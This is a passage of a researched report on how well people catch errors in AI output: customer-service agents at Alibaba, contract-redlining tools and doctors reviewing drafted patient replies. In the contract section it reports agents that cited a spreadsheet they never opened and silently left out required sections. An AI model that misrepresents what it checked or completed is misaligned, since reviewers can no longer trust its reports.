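Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat. The averages Wang and colleagues report imply that these customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before an employee arrived, compared with about three in the technical escalations. By then the customer had explained the problem several times without getting it solved. The software looked for expressions of frustration, so it could act only after the agent had frustrated the customer.

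Employees also sent fewer messages after taking over from the agent in these chats, 8.9 on average compared with about 10 after the other escalations, and replied a little more slowly than after technical ones. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score what the employees wrote, and checked a sample of its scores against human judgements. Employees who took over from the agent with an upset customer asked fewer useful questions, proposed less specific solutions and took less initiative, but showed as much empathy as in other chats.

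Wang and colleagues explain this with *learned helplessness*, a psychological theory that people stop trying when they believe their efforts make no difference. An employee who inherits a furious customer may decide that nothing they say will help. This explanation is believable, but the difference is only one message fewer, and an angry customer may simply leave sooner. The researchers did not ask employees why they acted this way.

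Pay may also have mattered. Alibaba paid staff per chat for all their work, but Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for the chats that the agent could not handle. If the bonus was limited to those chats, staff had little financial reason to watch the agent closely. This could help explain why they stepped in unprompted in only 12% of the agent's chats. It cannot explain why they tried harder after a technical escalation, since the pay was the same.

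When employees stepped in on their own, they usually did so early, while the customer was still fairly calm. Ratings fell by about half a point in these chats, roughly half as much as in emotional escalations, and retrials may even have declined. This pattern suggests that early takeovers work better, but Alibaba did not randomize the timing. Employees may have chosen chats they knew they could fix, while the software selected the emotional escalations because those customers were angry. The pairing cannot correct for this because it matches chats only on how they began. An upset customer's chat is therefore paired with one that probably went better, which makes the late takeover look worse than it was.

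Companies could try employing people who only supervise, so that takeovers happen earlier. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice trouble sooner, but also to lose touch with ordinary cases and become exhausted from dealing with angry customers. The other staff would no longer benefit from the agent taking over some of their work. A more sensitive warning system could also lead to earlier takeovers, but it would interrupt employees for many customers who would have been fine.

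### The chats that nobody took over

In the remaining 35% of the agent's chats, an employee could have stepped in but did not, so these chats come close to full automation. Wang and colleagues report them as 64.6% shorter, but converting the coefficient gives about 48%. The retrial rate was 0.6 points lower than in the paired chats, and the margin of error makes an increase of more than about 1.2 points unlikely. By this measure, the agent solved these customers' problems about as well as an employee, in about half the time. The reduction in labour may be larger than the reduction in time, because the employee wrote none of the messages.

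Customers nevertheless rated these chats 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication, because the customers were no more likely to return for another chat. If so, a newer model that communicates better could remove much of the disadvantage. Some customers may also dislike talking to a machine however well it writes, or may have received a worse answer but decided that another chat wasn't worth the trouble.

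The comparison is biased in the agent's favour here, for the same reason that it is biased against the late takeovers. Employees left these chats to the agent because they were going well, while the paired chats include some that turned out to be difficult. Alibaba could not tell in advance which chats would need no help, so a company that removed its employees would have to leave the other 65% to the agent too.

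Sorting requests by subject would help, though. Wang and colleagues' breakdown of topics implies that the agent finished about 46% of its payment chats without a takeover, but only about 8% of its after-sales chats. On these figures, full automation was already a reasonable choice for some payment questions in 2024, at least for a company that cared more about speed than ratings. It would have been a poor choice for after-sales complaints, such as one about a broken lamp.

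### Why the two experiments are not a contest

Ratings rose in the experiment with the assistant and fell in the one with the agent. But Alibaba never assigned staff at random to one system or the other, and the two experiments differ in many ways, so the results don't show that an assistant that proposes is better than an agent that acts.

| | Assistant | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,940, all with under a year in the job | 647, with about a year on average |
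| Cases | After-sales chats of all kinds | Standard requests, many about payments |
| Length of the test | Four weeks | 17 days |
| Retrial rate | Within three days | Within seven days |
| What the model produced | A diagnosis and one solution for an employee | Messages and actions that reached the customer |
| Rating | +0.042 | −0.412 |

The longer window includes more returning customers, so the retrial rates themselves are not comparable. Staff experience matters too, because newer staff in the first experiment had more to gain from help.

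The control groups may also have worked differently. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its staff on 20 February 2024, the day after the first experiment ended, so the control staff in August may have been using it. If so, the second experiment compared an agent with people who already had drafts to work from. Wang and colleagues do not describe it that way, and they mention no assistant in their account of the control group.

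Neither experiment tests a list of options like the one in Meincke and Terwiesch's third workflow. An employee who sees "refund" beside "exchange" might notice a wrong diagnosis more often than one who sees a single suggestion, but these data cannot show whether this happens.

The experiments do fit the argument that a person can prevent more harm by deciding before the customer sees anything. An employee who recognised a bad suggestion from the assistant lost at most a few seconds, but one who recognised a mistake by the agent often had to win back a customer who had already read it.

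### How reliable service agents are in 2026

Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023 and the agent in 2024, when agents were much less dependable than they are now. Researchers usually test agents with simulated customers. A demanding measure counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on every try, because a shop needs the same request to have the same result each time. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test with simulated customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries but solved only 25% of the tasks on all eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

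The best recent evidence comes from the software company Salesforce. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 business tasks in nine areas, including retail, payments and customer support, and ran every task three times. A language model played the customer, and the agent could change records in a simulated company database. Programs then checked whether the agent had taken the right actions in the right order and had changed the right records and no others. A task counted as solved only if the agent passed every check that applied to it.

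The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 85.5% of tasks in an average run and 78.2% in all three runs. If it had an equal chance of solving every task, independently on each try, it would have solved only about 63% in all three runs (0.855³). Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. A company that tests its agent thoroughly can identify the kinds of request that the agent always fails and have its staff handle them.

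Tasks that an agent fails only occasionally are harder to find, and a stable average can hide them. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) ran 100 simulated complaints five times each with three models and found that average scores varied little between runs. In the Salesforce test, Gemini solved 480 tasks in both its second and third runs, but the results for 30 tasks differed between the two.

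Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas. The 16 systems solved an average of 56% of these tasks in the first run. Gemini solved 63%, and the best system in this area, Muse Glimmer 30B, solved 68%. The 16 did not include the newest flagship models, and Banerjee and colleagues ran the agents at low reasoning effort, so the best available agents would probably do better. The systems were also not compared with human employees, who would fail some of these checks too.

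Agents do even worse when they have to look up the company's rules. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced a test in which agents serve bank customers and must find the relevant policies among 698 documents. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that the best model in the original paper solved 25.5% of the tasks on a single try, and that the best result with the right documents supplied was 39.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a regularly updated ranking, with 51.3%. Agents are improving quickly at this work, but the leader still fails almost half of the tasks.

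Someone who reads only the conversation would miss some of the remaining failures. In 650 attempts across the 16 systems in the Salesforce test, the agent's messages passed their check but the task as a whole failed. In one example, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It took the required actions in the right order and gave the customer a satisfactory reply, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. An employee reviewing the agent's messages could have approved every one and still missed the second purchase.

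## Contract review in which the model proposes clauses and a lawyer chooses

A mistake in a contract can go unnoticed for years, until something goes wrong and the two sides check who has to pay. Companies therefore have lawyers read contracts before signing them. Several software firms now sell tools in which a language model reads the contract first and proposes changes for a lawyer to accept, edit or reject.

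These tools usually work from a *playbook*, a company's written list of the contract terms it prefers, can accept and must refuse. Large legal departments had playbooks long before language models, mainly so that junior lawyers could negotiate routine contracts without asking a senior colleague about every clause. The model takes over part of the junior lawyer's job by finding where the other side's draft departs from the playbook and marking it up with *redlines*, the visible insertions and deletions that the two sides exchange.

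### From a playbook to a marked-up draft

Products differ in detail, but the process usually has six steps.

1. **Split the contract.** The software divides the document into clauses. The system in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) also collects similar revisions from past contracts and related provisions from the current one, so that the model does not judge a clause in isolation.
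2. **Compare it with the playbook.** The model tests the contract against each rule. The prompt in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) tells the model to treat each check independently and to return the relevant lines, an explanation, a verdict and any assumptions it made.
3. **Flag departures.** In a review task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the software must return an overall verdict, a list of violations and a separate list of clauses too ambiguous to rule on. The task uses four different company policies, because a clause that a cautious company must refuse may be perfectly acceptable to another.
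4. **Propose wording.** The software shows the company's preferred clause and one or more fallbacks, each with a reason.
5. **Let the lawyer choose.** The lawyer picks a version, edits it, writes a new one or leaves the other side's text alone.
6. **Record the change.** The software stores the old text, the new text, the lawyer's name and the reason.

This design gives the lawyer several options that differ in substance, because a person wrote the preferred clause and the fallback as different positions. It therefore avoids the main difficulty with asking a model for three answers, which is that they may differ only in wording. The software can also paste in the stored text, much as Smart Reply used only stock answers. The model then cannot invent a clause, though it can still miss the problem.

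LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, uses separate guidelines of this kind. *The Contract Review Benchmark* (LegalOn, 2026) compares eleven models on 21 of them and lists numerical limits and cross-references among the things that general-purpose models get wrong. LegalOn has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but both kinds of error are easy to imagine in a clause about money.

### A liability cap of one month's fees

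Suppose a shop rents warehouse software for $100,000 a year. The contract has a *liability cap*, the most the supplier must pay if its software causes the shop a loss. In its playbook, the shop prefers a cap of 12 months' fees, with no cap for losses from a data breach. As a fallback, it will accept a cap of 24 months' fees that covers all losses, including those from a data breach. Its lawyers must refuse any cap below 12 months' fees.

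The supplier's draft sets the cap at one month's fees for everything. The table shows how much of two possible losses the shop would bear.

| Wording | The supplier pays at most | Software failure costing $150,000 | Data breach costing $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's draft | $8,333 | $141,667 | $591,667 |
| Preferred clause | $100,000, or the full loss after a data breach | $50,000 | $0 |
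| Fallback | $200,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

If the lawyer misses the line, the software failure costs the shop $91,667 more than it would under the preferred clause, and the breach costs it $591,667 more. Fifteen minutes of a lawyer's time might cost $50. Even if the software failure were the only risk, a reading that was sure to catch the line would pay for itself if the chance of that failure were above about one in 1,800.

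The model can do most of this work. Once the software has found the right number, comparing one month with 12 is simple, and ordinary code can do it more reliably than a language model.

Choosing between the preferred clause and the fallback is harder. The fallback has the higher cap and is better for the shop after an ordinary failure, but far worse after a data breach. The right choice depends partly on what information the supplier will hold. The draft may describe only stock levels, while the lawyer knows from a phone call that the shop plans to connect its customer accounts in the spring.

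The supplier's finances matter too. If the supplier is a ten-person firm that could pay only $250,000 before going bankrupt, its promise to cover a $600,000 breach in full would leave the shop $350,000 short. The fallback would leave the shop $400,000 short, so accepting it would give up $50,000 of protection instead of the $400,000 that the table suggests. A lawyer who knows this might offer the fallback early and ask for something more useful in return, such as the right to leave the contract after a breach.

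*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which proposes a format for recording joint work by people and AI, gives an invented example. Three hours before a contract has to go out, a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a cap of 12 months' fees. Ninety minutes later, a partner reads it and changes the cap to 24 months because the client belongs to a top tier with its own terms. The log records both figures, the partner's reason and a note that the junior should have passed the file on after seeing the client's name.

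Although the example is meant to show a senior person's judgement, the log also includes a reference to the section of the firm's written policy on top-tier clients. The software could have looked up the client's tier and shown the right clause from the start. Some of what lawyers call knowledge of the deal is information the tool hasn't been given access to. A company could reasonably have the software collect answers to a few questions first, such as whether the supplier will hold personal data, and keep the lawyer's time for what remains.

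### Four kinds of contract error

*Invented terms* are hallucinations in the usual sense. A model might refer to a "standard data annex" that does not exist, or add a notice period that nobody agreed to. A lawyer can see these errors on the page and look them up if there is time. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which examined AI agents' work on legal tasks, found a related fault that is harder to see. Some agents cited a spreadsheet in their final answer without opening it. The cited figure may be right or wrong, but the citation makes it look as though somebody checked it.

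*Misread definitions* arise because contracts give ordinary words special meanings. The supplier's draft might limit liability to "the Fees payable in one Charging Period" and define "Charging Period" eleven pages earlier as a calendar month. A lawyer who assumes the period is a year will find the clause acceptable, and so will a model that receives it without the definition.

Splitting a contract into clauses makes this kind of error more likely. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tests for this weakness by hiding 16 contradictions in four long documents, one of them a software licence and joint development agreement. Each contradiction is between two distant sections that are both fine on their own, and the documents are too long to fit in any one AI agent's portion. The test also includes copies without the contradictions, because a reviewer that reports contradictions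 everywhere would otherwise score well.

*Broken cross-references* usually come from editing. If someone inserts a new clause 9, the old clause 14.3 becomes 15.3, and an exception that refers to "clause 14.3" may now point to the wrong subject or to nothing. In the shop's contract, this could remove the exception for data breaches without anyone changing its wording. *Introducing Proofread* (2026), from another vendor, Spellbook, describes a feature that flags broken references, terms used but never defined, and terms defined but never used. Spellbook also reports that more than 60% of the contracts companies file with the American securities regulator contain drafting errors, so people evidently make many such mistakes without AI.

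A missing clause can be the most expensive flaw in a contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute over building work. The contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, a clause that stops one side from claiming indirect losses such as lost profits. The builder became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

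A missing clause is hard to notice because nothing on the page reminds the lawyer of it. A lawyer can react to a bad liability cap on reaching it, but if the contract has no cap, every clause they read is acceptable. To find the gap, they have to remember what the contract should contain and keep track of what has come up so far. A missing phrase can be even harder to notice. If the supplier deletes "except for data breaches" from an otherwise standard liability clause and sends a copy without tracked changes, the lawyer finds the clause in the expected place and may tick it off.

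The software can also overlook missing clauses. If it goes through the contract clause by clause, looking for a rule that matches each one, it never checks the rules that no clause matches. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method that works in both directions. It splits the company's template into its main points and checks whether the contract contains each one, which reveals what is missing. It then checks whether the template contains each clause of the contract, which reveals what the other side has added. Each missing point should appear to the lawyer as a row, such as "Data breach exception: no matching text found", because a blank space would be easy to overlook.

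Models also drop text themselves. The agents in *Parthenon Law* sometimes lost planned sections while rewriting long documents, or left out required contracts and sections without mentioning it. The paper proposes two simple checks that don't rely on the lawyer's memory, which are comparing the document before and after each edit and using a completeness checklist before release.

### How well models mark up contracts

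Lawyers did better than AI in an early comparison, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* from February 2025, which used questions from large American law firms. The redlining part had 20 tasks, such as bringing a clause into line with a standard one or explaining what the other side had changed, and the answers had to pass 69 checks in total. A staffing company hired ordinary independent lawyers, who did not know they were in a study, to answer the same questions as if for a client.

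| Respondent | Share of redlining checks passed |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 79.7% |
| Harvey Assistant | 59.4% or 65.0% |
| Vincent AI | 53.6% |

Vals AI gives two figures for Harvey, one in the text and one in the table. The 59.4% figure is probably correct, because it is the only one that corresponds to a whole number of the 69 checks (41). The lawyers passed 55 checks and Vincent passed 37.

The two products did well at comparing short, labelled pieces of text but badly with a formatted document that already had the changes marked. In one case, the other side had added a single clause. Vincent did not identify which text was new, and Harvey reported the new clause along with many changes that nobody had made. The lawyers found the clause easily. Vals AI tested the products' general assistants rather than their dedicated redlining features, so the result may be unfair to the products. The models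 behind them are also now old.

In another of the report's tasks, the tools had to extract every disclaimer of warranties from a contract. Each tool found at least one of the three, but none found them all. A model may stop after the first thing it finds. Lawyers made a different kind of omission when asked whether a contract allowed termination for a breach. They correctly answered yes but left out that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All the tools included this detail, but a lawyer who knows what matters may leave out something that seems obvious.

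RedlineBench, a newer test, treats redlining as a negotiation. The data company micro1 and Crosby, a law firm built around AI, had lawyers negotiate software contracts between a small vendor and much larger customers over four turns. The models then took over at various points. Each model had only its own side's playbook, and a panel of three language models judged its changes against what the lawyers had considered important. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%. Micro1 reports no score for a second group of lawyers, who would probably disagree with the first group on many points, so the result does not show how the model compares with a lawyer.

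The models did much better on checks that required them to accept one of the other side's changes, passing between 80% and 99%, than on checks that required them to refuse one, where they passed between 6% and 50%. A model that accepted almost everything would get similar results. Part of the bias toward accepting was intended, because in one of the three scenarios the vendor was told that it had to win the deal, but the gap also appeared in the other two.

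When the model accepts a change from the other party, it leaves no mark for the lawyer to review. A cap of one month's fees that the model wrongly accepts looks like any clause that needed no attention, whereas a good clause that it wrongly strikes out appears with a red line through it. A product should therefore list the changes the model accepted, with the playbook rule behind each one, as well as the changes it made.

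Models were also worse at choosing where to start. In the opening turn, when there were no earlier changes to respond to, GPT-5.5 scored 30.3% and the others between 17.9% and 22.6%. In later turns, all of them scored between 50% and 59%. The lawyers agreed most about what mattered in the opening turn, so differing tastes cannot easily explain the low scores.

Even a correct proposal can be hard to check if it rewrites too much. The lawyers' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. Multiplying average length by the number of edits gives about 13,800 characters of changes for a lawyer to read when checking GPT-5.5's work on one contract, compared with about 3,000 when checking another lawyer's. The other side's lawyers also have to read the changes, and may become suspicious of a whole new paragraph where changing three words would have been enough.

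### Proofreading and false alarms

One might expect models to do better at the last check before signing, which lawyers call scrubbing, because it is tedious work that requires attention more than judgement. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contracts in which experienced lawyers had inserted misused definitions, wrong references and inconsistent language. Nine lawyers worked on the 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a general-purpose language model that Thomson Reuters developed with a focus on law, tax and journalism.

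Bang and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of errors a model finds, for each type of error and averaged the results. Only one model reached 0.75. In an earlier version of *ContractScrub*, only one had exceeded 0.60. This result is disappointing for a task that suits computers so well, but the gap between the versions suggests that models may soon do better.

A tool with imperfect recall can still help. Suppose a contract has 20 errors and a lawyer working alone would find 14, leaving six. A model with a recall of 0.75 misses only five, so the contract improves even if the lawyer deals only with the errors the model lists. A model with a recall of 0.60 misses eight. The lawyer must then find at least three of those to do better than working alone, which requires reading the contract as well as the list. But people may stop reading the contract once a tool marks it as checked.

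A model can also find errors by objecting to everything. Roy Choudhury and colleagues altered more than 7,500 contracts by introducing ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws and contradictions. On one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected between 90% and 96% of the altered contracts, depending on the type of flaw. But only about half of the contracts it flagged had been altered, so its warnings were little better than guesses.

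These results do not show that omissions are harder for models to detect than other flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected them about as often as the rest, although a model that flags nearly every contract would do so whatever the flaw was. The four models tested are also outdated, another language model wrote the flaws, and the three people who checked a quarter of them were specialists in language technology, not lawyers. The results are still a reason for caution about products that advertise how many problems they find, because a lawyer who has dismissed ten false alarms in a contract may dismiss a valid warning about the liability cap just as quickly.

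### Drafts that match or beat a lawyer's

Models do better when they write a first draft from instructions. In September 2025, the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers' drafts were reliable in 56.7% of tasks. The best tool, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, and the best lawyer reached 70%.

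The best tool beat the best lawyer by a single draft, producing 22 reliable drafts out of 30 (73.3%) to the lawyer's 21 (70%). The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task. With 13 tools, that leaves about two per task from people, so the lawyers' average is uncertain. These results don't show that AI drafts contracts better than lawyers do. However, more than four in ten of the lawyers' drafts were also unreliable, so the study doesn't support the common assumption that the lawyer's draft is the safe one.

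Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) also gives averages of 57% for the AI tools and 61.5% for people and AI together. The combination did slightly better than the average lawyer and the average tool, which would count as complementarity if the difference were larger than chance would explain. It did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A company wanting reliable first drafts might have gained more from picking a better model than from adding a lawyer to an average one.

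The strongest experimental evidence comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 127 law students were given six realistic tasks. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned which tool, if any, each student used for each task.

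Both tools raised the quality of students' work in four of the six tasks and their speed in five. Quality did not improve in the only contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement, perhaps because the students could already find a good template for such a common document. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reported an earlier trial with GPT-4, found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality, so the newer tools were a clear improvement.

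Students in the trial also left in hallucinations that they were free to remove. Their finished work contained 11 when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students used each tool for about 250 assignments, so the o1-preview work had roughly one hallucination for every 23 assignments. These counts exclude any hallucinations the students removed, and law students are less experienced than the lawyers who would normally check a contract.

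Vendors report better results. In Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*, lawyers who used Harvey's tool to extract terms from contracts did at least 5% better than either the lawyers or the model alone. That would be complementarity, but Harvey's staff decided who was right whenever the lawyers and the model disagreed. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes a test by another vendor, Ivo, in which a lawyer took about ten hours to review 19 contracts, or 32 minutes each. Ivo's tool took under three minutes per contract and, according to Ivo, came close to the lawyer in quality.

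These studies compare drafts, marked-up contracts or lists of errors. None tests the design in which a lawyer chooses between a preferred clause and a fallback. A useful test would be to give lawyers the shop's liability clause, along with the facts about customer data and the supplier's finances, and count how often they pick the better option. Without such a test, the case for leaving the choice to the lawyer depends on the argument that the choice requires facts the model lacks and that models are poor at refusing what the other side wants.

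That argument is weak for routine contracts. If a non-disclosure agreement matches the playbook on every point, a lawyer has no fallback to choose and little to add. A company could let the software approve such agreements and send a lawyer only those with a departure from the playbook, a missing clause or an ambiguous term. The approved agreements would still bind the company, so it would need to know how often the software wrongly reports a match. It could estimate this by having a lawyer read a random sample of them, which would take much less time than reading them all.

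### A lawyer's duty to check

Lawyers have less freedom than shops to decide that checking isn't worthwhile. In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the main US professional body for lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state has its own binding rules, but it interprets the association's model rules, on which most states base theirs. Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand the tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and remains responsible for the work. Senior lawyers must also supervise how their colleagues and staff use such tools.

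Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts may first test the tool by reading a smaller set and comparing those contracts with their summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not have to read all the remaining contracts. A company might sample routine agreements in a similar way, but the lawyer would learn little from a test on summaries about whether the same tool rejects a bad liability cap.

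Courts have punished lawyers who did not check a model's output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and got court decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited, though his signature was supposed to be the human check. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

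The airline's lawyers had looked for the decisions and reported within about two weeks that they could not find them. A contract rarely gets a second reading from an opponent looking for mistakes to report. If the shop's lawyer overlooks a cap of one month's fees, the supplier's lawyer will probably notice but has no reason to mention it.

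## Doctors who check drafted replies to patients

Doctors also check a model's drafts when they answer patients' messages, and here researchers have counted how many wrong drafts get through. Patients in the United States can write to their doctors through an online portal. Generative AI helps staff deal with these messages at more than 100 health systems, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Like Taobao's assistant, these tools typically offer a single draft, but a mistake can harm a patient much more than losing a refund would.

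### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI drafts to review. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
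- One missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child who showed the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed about two-thirds of the wrong drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them.

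Depending on the error, seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent the wrong draft without any edits. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to see whether its doctors are reading the drafts would have counted this second group as having checked them.

These doctors' detection rate, *d* in the formula for checking drafts, is about one-third. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the doctor spoils 1% of the good ones, as in the earlier invented example, checking reduces the errors in 1,000 replies from 50 to about 43. If only 2% are wrong, checking raises the total from 20 to about 23. The 1% is a guess, though, and catching one case of ketoacidosis would outweigh many clumsy edits.

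The sample was small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be from 41% to 85%. The patients were also fictitious, so some doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work. But an error rate of four in 18 is high, and people probably become less watchful when errors are rarer. Since all 20 doctors had drafts, the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

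### Drafts in everyday use

In practice, doctors don't use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the model. Doctors preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones.

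NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft, compared with 355 seconds when they started from nothing. Time spent looking at unneeded drafts can outweigh this saving of 24 seconds, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. If staff answer 200 of 1,000 messages and begin 19.4% of those answers from a draft, they save about 16 minutes in total. If they also spend two seconds glancing at each of the 800 unneeded drafts, they lose nearly 27 minutes.

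Other hospitals report similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Staff in live systems used between 12% and 36% of drafts, and in one study they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 doctors in San Diego, doctors with drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Drafts may still make the work less tiring, as staff in another study in the review reported a lower workload and less exhaustion even though they saved no time.

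The share of drafts that doctors use does not show how many wrong ones they reject, and the same was true of the suggestions that help-desk staff followed. Mistakes can do more harm here than at a help desk. Hu and colleagues review a simulation with cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### How much of a draft a doctor would keep

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, Dartmouth College, 2026) uses 146,000 real conversations between patients and clinicians to estimate how much work it would take to edit drafted replies. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of these conversations and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages each from the rest. The hospital did not allow the models to answer live messages, so the researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had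 written without the draft.

A second model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. The researchers then calculated two shares. *Precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and *recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They combined the two as

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the doctor wants a five-sentence reply that uses two of them. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.4 and the score is 0.27. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 27% reduction in editing, although the doctor would still have to delete eight sentences and write three.

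The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. Clinicians answering the same message write very different replies, so a draft can score low without being wrong. A low score means that the draft contains many choices that another competent person would not have made.

Some of the differences matter more than style. The table shows how often replies contained each kind of content.

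| Content | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Models after special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The unadapted models tended to explain and recommend when a clinician would have asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

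Seegmiller and colleagues adapted models to eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy and questions about symptoms, which they had worked out with 13 doctors and nurses. They did not test adapting models to individual doctors, though Dartmouth also reports that this can improve accuracy by 33% and reduce editing by 26%. The 33% is the improvement of models adapted to the shared themes over models without them. The 26% compares the best model's draft with having no draft, and most of it does not come from adaptation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.23 without the themes and 0.26 with them, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

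The researchers recommend adapting models to individual clinicians as the next step, because clinicians differ so much. This would probably reduce editing, but it could make checking harder. A doctor who tends to forget to ask about pregnancy would get drafts that also leave out the question, and would find nothing odd about them.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that doctors will benefit substantially once they need to edit less than 30% of a draft. If they have to edit 75%, he says, writing from scratch may be quicker. For the best drafts in the study, the share that needs editing is closer to 75% than to 30%.

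### Where review removed most of the errors

The evidence on edited clinical notes is more encouraging. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated and speech recognition software had turned into text. Two groups of people then corrected the text in turn, and the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. The study predates today's language models. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites these figures to show that human review reduced clinically significant errors.

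| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 63.6% | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed it | 7.8% | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. The doctors reduced the remaining significant errors by 49%, which is better than in Biro's experiment but still leaves about half. They removed only about 27% of the minor errors, so they seem to have concentrated on the significant ones.

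Both groups had an advantage over a doctor reading a drafted reply. Transcriptionists correct text for a living and can check it against the recording, and the doctors had dictated the notes themselves. A doctor reading a draft about a child with stomach pain has no correct version to compare it with and must work out what the reply should contain.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues describe one error that got through both checks. A doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore described a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

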